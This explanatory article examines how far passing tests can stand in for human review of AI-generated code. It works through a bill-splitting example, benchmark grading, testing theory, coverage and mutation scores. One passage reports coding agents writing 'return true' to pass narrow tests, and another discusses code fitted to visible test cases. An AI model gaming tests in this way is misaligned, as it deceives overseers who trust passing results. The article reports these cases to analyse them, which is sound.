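# Passing tests as a partial substitute for human review of AI-generated code

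## How tests and human reviewers judge generated code

An automated test is a small program that runs another program and checks its output. In code review, someone other than the author reads a change, usually before it enters the product. Software teams have long used both, but language models make this harder because they can write code faster than anyone can read it, while a computer can still run the tests in minutes. As a result, some generated code is now put into use because it passed its tests, with little or no human review. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much passing the tests shows about the code.

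### One function and three test cases

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that splits a restaurant bill, and the model returns the Python below. The text in triple quotes, called a docstring, states what the function has to do. The three lines at the bottom are tests.

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    """Split a bill, in whole cents, into one share per person.
    The shares must add up to the total and differ by at most one cent."""
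    return [total // people] * people

assert split_bill(900, 3) == [300, 300, 300]
assert split_bill(1000, 4) == [250, 250, 250, 250]
assert split_bill(500, 1) == [500]
```

Each `assert` line is a *test case*, which consists of an *input* (a bill of 900 cents, three people) and a check on the result. The *oracle* is whatever determines whether the result is right. Here it is the list to the right of the double equals sign, which somebody had to work out beforehand, but a trusted older program or a person looking at the output could also serve. The three cases together form a *test suite*, and a program *passes* the suite if every check succeeds, as they all do here. *Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter on practice at Google, gives an even smaller example, in which the test runs 2 minus 5 on a calculator and compares the answer with −3. Bender says every automated test looks much like that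 at its core.

The function is also wrong. When it splits 1,000 cents among three people, it returns three shares of 333, which add up to only 999. A wrong program that passes its suite is a *false accept*. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, a *false reject*, in which a correct program fails. If the suite had a fourth case that required shares of 334, 333 and 333 for the same bill, in that order, a program that gave the extra cent to the last person would fail the test despite satisfying the docstring. An oracle that checked the sum of the shares and the difference between the largest and smallest would have avoided both errors on this bill.

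Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2024), in *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation*, define a program as correct *with respect to* a set of test cases *T* = {*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ} if it is correct on every *t*ᵢ. This is weaker than *functional correctness*, which in the strict sense means doing what the specification requires on every permitted input. `split_bill` is correct with respect to its three test cases but is not functionally correct. Researchers who grade models often use "functional correctness" for the weaker property, which makes the two easy to confuse.

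### What a reviewer does

On sites such as GitHub, where programmers store and share code, they propose a change by opening a *pull request* with a description and a *patch* (the lines to add and remove). A reviewer who has worked with money would probably spot the lost cent in `split_bill`, but finding such faults is only part of a reviewer's job.

Google requires review of almost every change to its code, and its engineers have described the process in a book chapter. The author uploads the patch and a description, reviewers comment, and the author revises until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". Every change needs three approvals, though one person often gives them all. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase decides whether the change belongs there, and considers how hard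 it will be to maintain and whether the team has the expertise to do it. Someone with a company qualification in the programming language checks that the code follows the house style and is no more complex than necessary.

Other guides for reviewers list similar questions. freeCodeCamp's *What Google Taught Me About Code Reviews* includes whether the code behaves as its author intended and whether that behaviour is good for its users. These two are easy to confuse, but the answers can differ because an author can intend the wrong thing. Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* has reviewers check the design and look for unrelated changes in one pass, then check the quality of the code in another. Reviewers also look for security holes in code that can return the right answer to every ordinary user, such as code that puts the contents of a web form straight into a database command.

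Google's reviewers check correctness, but the company puts more weight on whether other people will still understand a change as the codebase grows. It reports that automated tests and similar tools have already made it less reliant on people to check correctness. Bender likewise describes how a reviewer of a thoroughly tested change can confirm that each case has a passing test instead of mentally tracing each one through the code. Tests had thus taken over part of the reviewer's work while people were still writing the code.

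### Grading models: HumanEval and SWE-bench

Generated code has led to new uses for tests, most visibly scoring the models themselves. Researchers used to score generated code mainly by its similarity to a human-written reference solution. One common measure was BLEU, a machine-translation metric that counts shared word sequences. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued for running the code instead. Many different programs can solve the same problem, so similarity to one of them is weak evidence that the code is correct, and in their data the BLEU scores of right and wrong solutions overlapped heavily. They also pointed out that developers already judge code by running it, since new code usually has to pass unit tests (tests of one small piece of a program) before a team integrates it.

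The HumanEval benchmark has 164 problems, which researchers wrote by hand because their model's training data already contained solutions to many published exercises. The model receives a function's name, its arguments and a docstring, and writes the body. The graders then run the program in a sandbox, which isolates faulty or malicious code from the rest of the machine. The program must pass every test for the problem, and problems have an average of 7.7 tests each. That average is middling among the benchmarks compared by Paul and colleagues, which range from 1.6 tests per task for DS-1000 and 3 for MBPP to 33.1 for ClassEval, with one expanded version of HumanEval far above the rest.

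A model that samples its output can write a different program at every attempt, so one attempt is a noisy measure. Chen and colleagues therefore reported *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes. They generated *n* = 200 programs for each problem, counted the number *c* that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

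The fraction is the chance that *k* programs drawn at random from the *n* are all failures. If 20 of the 200 pass, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%. (The obvious shortcut, 1 − 0.9¹⁰, gives 65%. It is a biased estimate, which is why they avoided it.)

The Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher rate is useful only to someone who has the tests to identify a passing program. Codex-S, a version with further training, produced at least one passing program in a hundred for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers instead chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, that program passed for 44.5% of the problems.

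HumanEval's functions stand alone and are mostly a few lines long. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from real projects instead. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's test files. They ran the tests before and after the human fix and dropped any task in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the model gets the issue text and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines without the tests, and has to produce a patch.

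To grade a model's patch, the evaluators restore the project to its state before the human fix, install it, add the test changes from the original pull request, apply the patch and run the tests. The patch must pass every test on two lists, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. *Fail-to-pass* tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check that the issue is gone. *Pass-to-pass* tests passed both before and after, so they check that the patch has not broken anything. Each task has at least one fail-to-pass test, 40% have two or more, and a median of 51 further tests check earlier behaviour. All of them come from the test files that the original pull request edited, so the grade does not cover the project's entire suite. They are *hidden tests*, which whoever writes the code cannot see while writing it.

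In the original experiments, the tests caught a model's faulty fix for an issue in Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A heading came out badly when a certain setting was on. The model edited the right function but made it behave as though the setting were always on, so a test that ran with the setting off failed.

The best model in the original paper's main comparison, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a top score of 80.9% on a 500-task subset that engineers had screened, and explains that the company has stopped reporting the measure, partly because of flaws in the tests. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) still applies the original grading rule in full, so a partial fix scores the same as no patch. Jimenez and colleagues did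 not claim that the rule was enough, and warned that the generated code, which they had judged only by running it, was often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human work.

### Training models and gating changes

The pass-or-fail verdict from tests also serves as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever scored well. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the reward for a patch is 1 if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and 0 otherwise. *CodeLift* (2026) describes this all-or-nothing reward as a standard recipe for training *coding agents*, language models that edit files and run commands over many steps. Its drawback is that a nearly correct patch gets the same score as a completely wrong one. Rewarding the share of tests passed would give partial credit, but that share can misrepresent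 progress, because one demanding test may cover one feature while a hundred trivial tests cover another, and many tests may have passed before the agent changed anything. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, explains that researchers keep using tests despite such problems because software can be executed and execution gives deterministic feedback.

In everyday development, tests can block a change from being merged. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes two separate settings for a project's main line of code. Administrators can require certain status checks, which are automated jobs that commonly include the test suite, to succeed before anyone merges a change, though a skipped check also satisfies the requirement. They can also require approving reviews from a set number of people. Administrators can allow a pull request to merge automatically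 once it meets whatever requirements they have chosen. If they require checks but not reviews and allow automatic merging, a change can be merged without anyone having read it.

Tests appeal to teams because they can be run often and, when designed to, give repeatable results. Bender notes that a team can run its tests thousands of times a day, and at Google a single large change can trigger hundreds of thousands of tests. Google's "small" tests run in one process and aren't allowed to use the network or the disk, which removes the main causes of inconsistent results.

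Testing can have large benefits. At one point in 2005, more than 80% of releases of Google's search server contained bugs that affected users and had to be rolled back. The team's technical lead began requiring tests with every code change, and within a year the number of emergency releases had halved, even though the number of changes was at a record high. This is a before-and-after comparison from a single team, and the code was written by people.

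Tests are also useful for generated code because their results don't depend on how well the code reads. Models tend to write tidy code with sensible names and confident comments, and a tired reviewer can mistake fluency for correctness. For example, a hurried reader might believe the docstring of `split_bill`, according to which the shares add up, but the docstring doesn't affect the result of a test that splits 1,000 cents three ways.

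### From "it passes" to "nobody need read it"

Some developers have dropped human code review entirely. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) states his team's rule at StrongDM: "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Willison (2026), who had seen a demonstration, confirms that nobody there even looks at the code. According to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, StrongDM makes access-management and security software, and its staff write the specifications, choose the scenarios and watch the scores.

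McCarthy does not think ordinary tests are enough. His agents took shortcuts, such as writing `return true` to pass narrow tests, so his team moved to end-to-end user stories, often stored outside the codebase. The team now estimates what fraction of runs would satisfy a user. McCarthy still treats good results as a reason not to read the code. Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, calls this a dark factory, as opposed to a light one that keeps people in the loop, and warns that people who stop reading their software will stop understanding it.

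The reasoning behind "it passes, so nobody need read it" usually goes unstated. Written out, it needs six premises.

1. The suite would fail any wrong program. For `split_bill`, that takes at least one bill that does not divide evenly.
2. The suite's expected results are right. Somebody had to decide what each share should be, and on a harder task that person or program may get it wrong.
3. The code was not fitted to the suite. An author who can see the three cases could return the three expected lists and calculate nothing.
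4. The suite checks everything that matters. Reviewers also judge security, design and future upkeep, so either the tests cover these or they are unimportant for the code in question.
5. The tests were made independently of the code. If one model writes both, a single misreading of the request can end up in both.
6. The tests are cheaper to check than the code. Somebody has to find out whether the suite is any good, and if that takes as long as reading the program, the team has saved nothing.

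The premises overlap. If a suite failed every wrong program, fitting code to it would be harmless, because only a correct program could pass. Fitting and shared misunderstandings are dangerous when a suite has gaps, because they make the code's faults more likely to fall in those gaps. Tests can save a reviewer some work even if the argument only partly succeeds. For example, a team whose suite covers behaviour well but security badly can ask someone to review the code for security alone.

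## What passing a finite set of tests proves

`split_bill` passed because it is correct on its three test cases. Its users want to know whether it splits every bill correctly, and passing tests can't prove that without an assumption about the untested bills. Failures are more conclusive. If the oracle is right, failing on one bill of 1,000 cents for three people proves the function wrong.

Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and each took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its lifetime, but every one had to be right because nobody knew in advance which would come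 up. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can only try a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing argument for the correctness of a circuit or a program has to use its internal structure.

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives an obvious exception to the rule in its title: a function with a finite set of inputs small enough to test in full. For example, splitting a bill of 1 to 10,000 cents among 1 to 20 people gives 200,000 possible inputs, and a computer can check them all in moments. Passing every check would prove `split_bill` correct for that range, but not for a bill of 10,001 cents.

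### When a test set would be a proof

Tests can amount to a proof without being exhaustive. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Their theorem depends on the *criterion*, a rule for choosing tests such as "include at least one bill that leaves a remainder".

Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, gives their definitions in logical notation. Let *D* be the set of permitted inputs, and let OK(*d*) mean that the program behaves correctly on input *d*. A test set *T* succeeds if the program is OK on everything in it, and *C*(*T*) means that *T* satisfies the criterion. A criterion is *reliable* if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict:

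$$\forall\, T_1, T_2 \subseteq D:\; C(T_1) \wedge C(T_2) \rightarrow \big(\text{Succeeds}(T_1) \leftrightarrow \text{Succeeds}(T_2)\big)$$

It is *valid* if, whenever the program is wrong somewhere, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion exposes a failure:

$$\forall\, d \in D:\; \neg\text{OK}(d) \rightarrow \exists\, T \subseteq D:\; C(T) \wedge \neg\text{Succeeds}(T)$$

If a criterion is both valid and reliable, passing any one of its test sets proves the program correct. Suppose the program passed one but was wrong on some input. Validity means it would fail another test set that satisfies the criterion. Reliability means it would then fail all of them, including the one it passed, which is a contradiction.

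For `split_bill`, the criterion "any three bills that divide evenly" is reliable, since every such set passes, but it isn't valid, because none of them exposes the lost cent. "Any one bill" is valid but not reliable. "At least one bill that leaves a remainder" is both, since every such set fails. But that criterion isn't reliable for a different wrong version, which gives all the spare cents to the first person. This version correctly splits 1,000 cents into 334, 333 and 333, but it splits 1,001 cents into 335, 333 and 333, which is wrong because the shares differ by two. To choose a criterion, someone would need to know what mistakes the program might contain, which is what the tests were meant to find out.

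A year after the theorem, Howden published the finding that no computable criterion meets both requirements, according to *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997). Researchers mostly gave up on ideal criteria and looked for practical ones. For example, Rapps and Weyuker (1985), in *Selecting Software Test Data Using Data Flow Information*, based theirs on the connections between where a program sets a variable and where it uses it. Zhu and colleagues concluded that it remained unclear exactly how satisfying such a criterion relates to a program's correctness.

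Testers usually generalize from a few inputs to all of them by assuming that inputs fall into groups. Weyuker and Ostrand made this assumption explicit by dividing the inputs so that, if the program is correct on one member of a group, it is correct on all of them. Bougé calls this a uniformity hypothesis and points out that it is about the program and its specification, however the tester selects tests. Reading `split_bill` shows that it has no special cases, so it will treat bills with the same number of people and the same remainder alike. If the function had a separate branch for bills above 100,000 cents, tests on smaller bills would not reveal it.

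Sometimes the structure of a program makes one test sufficient. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, proved this for a narrow class of LISP programs that only take lists apart and reassemble the pieces, without loops or conditions. If two such programs do no redundant work and agree on one suitable input, they agree on every input for which both are defined. But somebody has to establish separately that the program belongs to this class, because that can't be determined from its output on the test.

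### How often a passing program can still fail

Many programs are useful even if they occasionally fail, so it is worth asking how often a program that passed could still go wrong. Suppose it fails on a proportion *p* of the inputs it meets in real use. Somebody draws *n* of those inputs at random, independently of one another, and checks each result. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

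$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call the approximation the Rule of Three and describe it as very accurate for large *n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, state the rule for *n* above 30 and advise surgeons to remember it when they read that an operation has had no complications so far.

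If a program passes ten random tests, the exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 26%. The shortcut of dividing three by the number of tests is inaccurate for so few tests and gives 30%. A program that fails on a quarter of its inputs still has a better than 5% chance of passing all ten. With 764 tests, roughly the average per problem in the expanded version of HumanEval, the bound would be 0.39% if the tests were random draws from real use. A program that failed at that rate and ran a thousand times a day would fail about four times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

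Few suites justify the calculation, because it assumes random inputs and people usually choose test inputs by hand. The three tests of `split_bill` use parties of three, four and one, and all three totals divide evenly. Randomly drawn totals would all do so only about one time in twelve. Whoever wrote the tests chose round numbers, as people do, but the fault shows up only when the total leaves a remainder. Good testers deliberately try inputs such as zero, the empty list and the bill with a remainder, so four well-chosen tests may find a fault that thousands of random ones would miss. But there is no formula for turning "four well-chosen tests passed" into a failure rate. The tests also need to be independent, since ten tests of much the same thing provide little more evidence than one.

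Even a properly drawn sample gives a bound only for the pattern of use it came from. Zhu and colleagues distinguish *representative* random testing, which samples inputs as they occur in operation, from random testing that uses another distribution, such as one in which every input is equally likely. A booking system that mishandles 29 February could pass any number of tests drawn from its traffic in March. The bound also doesn't cover attacks, because attackers choose their own inputs. If one request in ten million makes a program leak a password, ordinary users may never send it, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly.

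### How likely a passing program is to be correct

The bound also doesn't depend on what the team knew beforehand, such as how hard the task was or how good the programmer was. Bayes' theorem can take that knowledge into account. As an invented example, suppose a model gets 60% of a certain kind of task right, and the suite accepts 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 600 are correct, of which 570 pass, and 400 are wrong, of which 80 pass. So 570 of the 650 passing programs, or 88%, are correct. If the suite accepted only 2% of wrong programs, just 8 of them would pass, and 99% of the passing programs would be correct.

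In general, if π is the share of programs that are correct before testing, *a* the share of correct programs that the suite accepts, and *b* the share of wrong ones that it accepts, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)\, b}$$

The answer depends heavily on π. Keeping *a* at 95%:

| Correct before testing | Correct among passes, if the suite accepts 20% of wrong programs | Correct among passes, if it accepts 2% |
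|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 84% |
| 30% | 67% | 95% |
| 60% | 88% | 99% |
| 90% | 98% | 99.8% |

A pass is therefore less reliable evidence on tasks the model often gets wrong. With the weaker suite, a pass leaves little doubt on a task the model usually gets right, but on a task it gets right one time in ten, most of the passing programs are wrong. This is a problem for anyone hoping to skip review, because people most want reassurance about the hard tasks.

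The false-accept rate *b* also matters much more than *a*. If the weaker suite accepted only 80% of correct programs instead of 95%, the probability that a passing program is correct would fall only from 88% to 86%. False rejects waste work but have little effect on that probability.

A team can't determine π or *b* from its test results alone. If 65% of programs pass, 60% might be correct, with a suite that accepts some wrong programs, or 68% might be correct, with a suite that accepts almost none. To tell these cases apart, someone has to check a sample of the passing programs by a stricter method, such as a much larger suite or careful reading. Both values may also change with the model. A better model raises π, but if its remaining mistakes are subtler, the old suite may accept a larger share of them.

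### When nobody knows the right answer

All these calculations assume that each test's verdict is correct, but a person or a program has to decide whether the output is right. This is easy for `split_bill`. For a climate simulation, or a program that looks for the cheapest delivery route through a thousand towns, the right output may be unknown in advance, and people often write such programs to find it. The difficulty of judging the output is called the *oracle problem*, which Weyuker examined in 1982.

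Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) survey how testers deal with this problem in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They define an imaginary ground truth that always gives the right answer and measure real oracles against it. An oracle is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong answer (a false accept) and *complete* if it never rejects a right one (a false reject). Barr and colleagues say that, in general, an oracle can't be both. For the bill of 1,000 cents, an oracle that accepts only the list 334, 333, 333 is sound but incomplete, because other orders are also right. A check that the shares add up to 1,000 is complete but unsound, because it also accepts 1,000, 0 and 0.

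Testers who can't specify the exact output can often still check a property that every correct output must have. For example, a delivery route must visit every town and use only roads that exist. A program that returns a route breaking either rule is wrong, but a route that follows both may still be very expensive. `split_bill` is unusually easy to check this way because the properties in its docstring determine everything about the output except the order of the shares. If the oracle checks those properties, a computer can test the function on thousands of random bills without anyone working out the answers.

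Another method, *metamorphic testing*, compares the outputs for related inputs. If every road costs the same in both directions, swapping the start and destination shouldn't change the cost of the cheapest route, and closing a road should never make the cheapest route cheaper. The tester can check these relations without knowing the cheapest route. Some relations catch more faults than others. Doubling both the bill and the number of people should produce the same shares twice over, and the faulty `split_bill` satisfies this on every input because it loses cents in the same way both times. Adding one cent to the bill should raise the sum of the shares by one cent. The faulty function fails this test because its shares add up to 999 cents whether three people split 1,000 or 1,001 cents.

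Other partial oracles come from an older version of the program, or from the fact that some behaviour, such as a crash, is obviously wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as heuristics that sometimes lead to the wrong decision. A reference program, for example, may have its own bugs. Barr and colleagues write that when nothing else is adequate, the final source of information is a person, who may know about informal, unwritten expectations and norms.

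This limits how much computing power can help. Barr and colleagues note that nearly four decades of research have brought many advances in generating test inputs automatically, but none that addresses how to check the results. A machine can easily produce 764 inputs, or three million. The 3/*n* bound requires a correct verdict on the result of each, and a partial oracle can provide that only for the kinds of failure it detects.

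### Simple faults and competent authors

Still, people have built a great deal of working software with modest test suites. The best explanation is that most faults are simple and show up often. For example, `split_bill` gives wrong results for two thirds of all bills split among three people. Its tests missed the fault only because they used round numbers. A test of ten random totals would miss it about once in 59,000 attempts.

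Two hypotheses make this more precise. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that a competent programmer who understands the task will write a program that is correct or close to a correct one. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) describes the *coupling effect*, which is that tests that uncover simple errors often also uncover much more complex ones.

Budd and colleagues show how the hypotheses support an argument for correctness. Suppose a program *P* passes a set of tests, and every program close to *P* either behaves identically to it on all inputs or gives a different result on at least one test. Suppose also that *P* or one of these neighbours is correct. If a neighbour is correct, it gives the right answer on every test, as *P* does, so no test distinguishes the two. The neighbour must therefore behave identically to *P* on all inputs, which means *P*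 is correct too.

There may be far too many neighbours to check. If the coupling effect holds, the tester need only distinguish *P* from copies with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. (The share of these copies that a suite detects is its mutation score.) Budd and colleagues proved a version of this for decision tables, which list what a program should do under each combination of yes-or-no conditions. Twenty conditions give over a million combinations, but a table with 10 rules has only 200 condition entries. Each entry has at most two single-entry changes to rule out, so 400 tests are enough. Under the theorem's assumptions, tests that rule out all these changes and exercise every rule prove the table correct. One assumption is that every rule leads to a different set of actions. Budd and colleagues also give a pair of tables that violate this assumption. Eight tests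 rule out every single-entry change to one table, yet the other table passes all eight and behaves differently on a ninth input. For ordinary programs, the coupling effect is an observation about typical faults, and DeMillo and colleagues claimed it only for "many cases".

Budd and colleagues conclude that a program that passes is either correct or "pathological", meaning it was not written by a competent programmer with a good understanding of the task. A team can often dismiss the second possibility for human colleagues, because it has interviewed them, seen their earlier work and perhaps discussed the task with them. This is harder with a language model, which can write fluent, well-organised code for a slightly different problem from the one it was given. The correct program may then be very different from the one it wrote, and tests that distinguish the code from slight variants of it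 would rule out only small mistakes.

Many of a model's mistakes are surely small slips, and modest test suites will catch most of those. The hypotheses are much less help with the faults that remain after an author, human or model, has revised the code until it passes. A fault that affects one input in 10,000 has about a 93% chance of getting through 764 random tests. One way to find out whether the wrong programs that models write mostly fail on many inputs or on few is to take programs that have already passed and test them more thoroughly.

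## Coverage and mutation score as measures of a test suite

A reviewer who relies on a test suite wants to know its false-accept rate, but measuring that requires a collection of realistic wrong programs, which few teams have. Most teams use substitute measures that a tool can calculate from the code and its tests.

*Line coverage* is the share of a program's executable lines that the suite runs. Researchers often count statements instead, which gives the same result when each line holds one statement. *Branch coverage* is the share of the program's decision outcomes that occur while the suite runs. An `if`, for example, has two outcomes, true and false.

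The altered copies behind the *mutation score*, mentioned above, are called *mutants*. A suite that passes on the original program *kills* a mutant if at least one test fails on it. Some mutants are *equivalent*, meaning that they behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test could kill them. The score leaves these out:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{mutants made} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

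### A fault that full coverage misses

Suppose the restaurant adds a service charge for large parties.

```python
def service_charge(total, people):
    """Return the service charge in whole cents: 10% of the bill,
    rounded down, for parties of six or more, and otherwise nothing."""
    charge = 0
    if people > 6:
        charge = total // 10
    return charge

assert service_charge(10000, 8) == 1000
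assert service_charge(10000, 2) == 0
```

The docstring says "six or more", but the code charges only parties of seven or more. The first test runs all four executable lines, so line coverage is 100%, but branch coverage is only 50% because the condition is never false. The second test raises branch coverage to 100%. Both tests pass despite the fault because neither uses a party of six.

Now suppose a tool makes five mutants. It changes `>` to `>=`, `>` to `<`, the starting charge from 0 to 1, `//` to `*`, and 10 to 11. The suite kills the last four and misses the first, so its mutation score is 80%. The surviving mutant differs from the original only for parties of six, which points the tester to the missing test:

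```python
assert service_charge(10000, 6) == 1000
```

This test passes on the mutant and fails on the original, because the mutant happens to be the correct program. Once the tester corrects the function, the same test kills the reverse mutant, which changes `>=` back to `>`.

The outcome depends on where the tester gets the expected result. Someone who ran the faulty function and copied its output would write `== 0` instead. That test also kills the `>=` mutant and raises the score to 100%, but it is a *misguided test*, which passes on the faulty code and would fail once the code was corrected. Coverage does not depend on the checks, so if the tester kept the function calls and deleted the comparisons, both coverage figures would still be 100%, while the mutation score would fall to zero.

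### Equivalent mutants

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives an example of an equivalent mutant. A loop adds one to a counter that starts at zero, and stops when the counter equals 10. Changing "equals 10" to "is at least 10" has no effect, because the counter always reaches 10 before it can exceed 10. No program can decide in every case whether a mutant is equivalent, so somebody has to inspect the surviving mutants by hand, which is slow and error-prone.

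Equivalent mutants make the mutation score hard to interpret. Suppose a suite kills 80 of 100 mutants. If none of the survivors is equivalent, its score is 80% and it has 20 gaps. If they all are, its score is 100% and these mutants reveal no gaps.

Large studies often avoid the inspection by assuming that any mutant the project's whole suite fails to kill is equivalent. Inozemtseva and Holmes used this method to class between 0.4% and 35% of the mutants in their five projects as equivalent, and they acknowledge that it tends to overestimate the number. It also gives the whole suite a perfect score by definition. With the two original tests of `service_charge`, it would class the `>=` mutant as equivalent to the faulty program, even though that mutant is the correct program.

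### Coverage and the number of tests

Inozemtseva and Holmes studied whether higher coverage itself helps a test suite find faults, or whether suites with higher coverage simply contain more tests. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests for five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. The suite sizes were fixed at 3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on, with 1,000 suites of each size per program. The researchers measured fault detection by the share of mutants each suite killed.

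They compared the measures using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures rank the suites in the same order and close to 0 when the rankings are unrelated. When they ignored suite size, τ between coverage and the share of all non-equivalent mutants killed was between 0.79 and 0.95. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was always lower, but the drop varied. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Branch coverage was little better than statement coverage.

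A suite that runs more code can kill more mutants, so Inozemtseva and Holmes also calculated a *normalized* score, which counts only mutants in lines the suite runs. For example, a suite that runs 50% of the code and kills 80% of the mutants there tests the code it runs more thoroughly than one that runs 60% and kills 70%. If the mutants are spread evenly, though, the second suite kills slightly more of the total, 42% against 40%. Coverage generally had a low correlation with the normalized score once suite size was fixed. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but should not be a target.

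Holmes later co-wrote a paper that disputes the method, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). In it, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues point out that developers add tests to exercise particular behaviour, rather than choosing a number of tests and then picking them at random, so size, coverage and fault detection rise together. When two quantities are this closely linked, holding one fixed necessarily weakens the apparent effect of the other.

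They also found a statistical problem with studies that correlate mutation scores with the detection of a single real fault. Detection is then a yes-or-no result, and if nearly every suite finds the fault, even a perfect predictor has little variation to explain. For one fault, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool exposed it. A random tenth of the pool would include at least one of those tests 91% of the time, which limits the correlation to about 0.56, a value that standard labels class as "moderate".

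Their own experiment used 231 real faults from Defects4J, a collection of bugs and fixes from open-source Java projects. They went through the developers' tests in random order and kept each one that covered new code or, in separate runs, killed a new mutant. Both methods found more faults than random selection of the same number of tests. Selecting by coverage worked at least as well as selecting by mutants until none of the remaining tests covered new code. After that, selecting by mutants still added useful tests. Using coverage first and then mutants worked best.

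The two papers are compatible with the view that coverage can be a good guide to what to test next, even if the final percentage is a poor measure of the suite. Mutants can serve the same purpose, and researchers have used them to strengthen SWE-bench. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a system at Meta that makes mutants representing particular kinds of fault and then generates tests to kill them.

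### When a model writes the tests

The tests in those experiments came from developers, who could base the expected results on what the program was supposed to do. A language model usually writes tests after seeing the code. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the earlier analyses on suites from 11 models, running two of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They took 318 Java methods from Defects4J, each in a buggy and a fixed version, and had every model write a suite for each version, which produced 101,123 tests. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

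For the suites written from fixed code, the researchers averaged each model's results and compared the 13 averages. Models with higher branch coverage detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.861 on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The mutation score over all of a method's mutants had a correlation of 0.863 with bug detection. The normalized score had a weaker correlation of 0.493, which could be chance with only 13 points. Limiting each suite to five or ten tests hardly changed the result for branch coverage, so the better models weren't simply writing more tests.

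Within a single model, coverage and mutation score correlated only weakly with bug detection. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 methods with that model's test suites, and the suites in samples with higher coverage or mutation scores were not much better at finding bugs. The scores could therefore help a team choose between models, but they are little help in deciding which of the chosen model's tests to trust.

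When the models saw the buggy version, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection, even between models. One bug was in a function that should treat two pieces of text as equal if they have the same contents, even when the program stores them in different formats. When a model saw the fixed code, it wrote a test asserting that the two texts were equal, and when it saw the buggy code, it wrote one asserting that they were not. Both tests make the same call, so they cover the same code, but only the first can find the bug.

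Mutation score could not be used in this setting because it requires a suite that passes on the original program. A test that exposes a bug in that program fails, so the tester would have to remove it before starting. Some test generators also reject such tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* describes another Meta system, TestGen-LLM, which keeps a generated test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage. These rules make sense for protecting working code against later changes, but they would discard a test that fails because of an existing bug.

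### Reaching a fault without noticing it

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues studied the case in which models write both the code and the tests in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs in large language models generated code?* (2026). Five models attempted the tasks in four Python benchmarks, using both the original task descriptions and deliberately defective ones, with ten attempts per prompt. Of the 233,300 resulting programs, 73,785 gave a different output from the reference solution on at least one test in an augmented suite.

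Most of these faults were easy to expose. The median fault was exposed by about a third of the tests, and about 16% of the faults were exposed by nearly every test. The researchers discarded any fault that at least a quarter of the tests exposed, then kept only the hardest remaining one for each task and model, which left 6,066. The results below therefore cover only hard faults, not model-written code in general.

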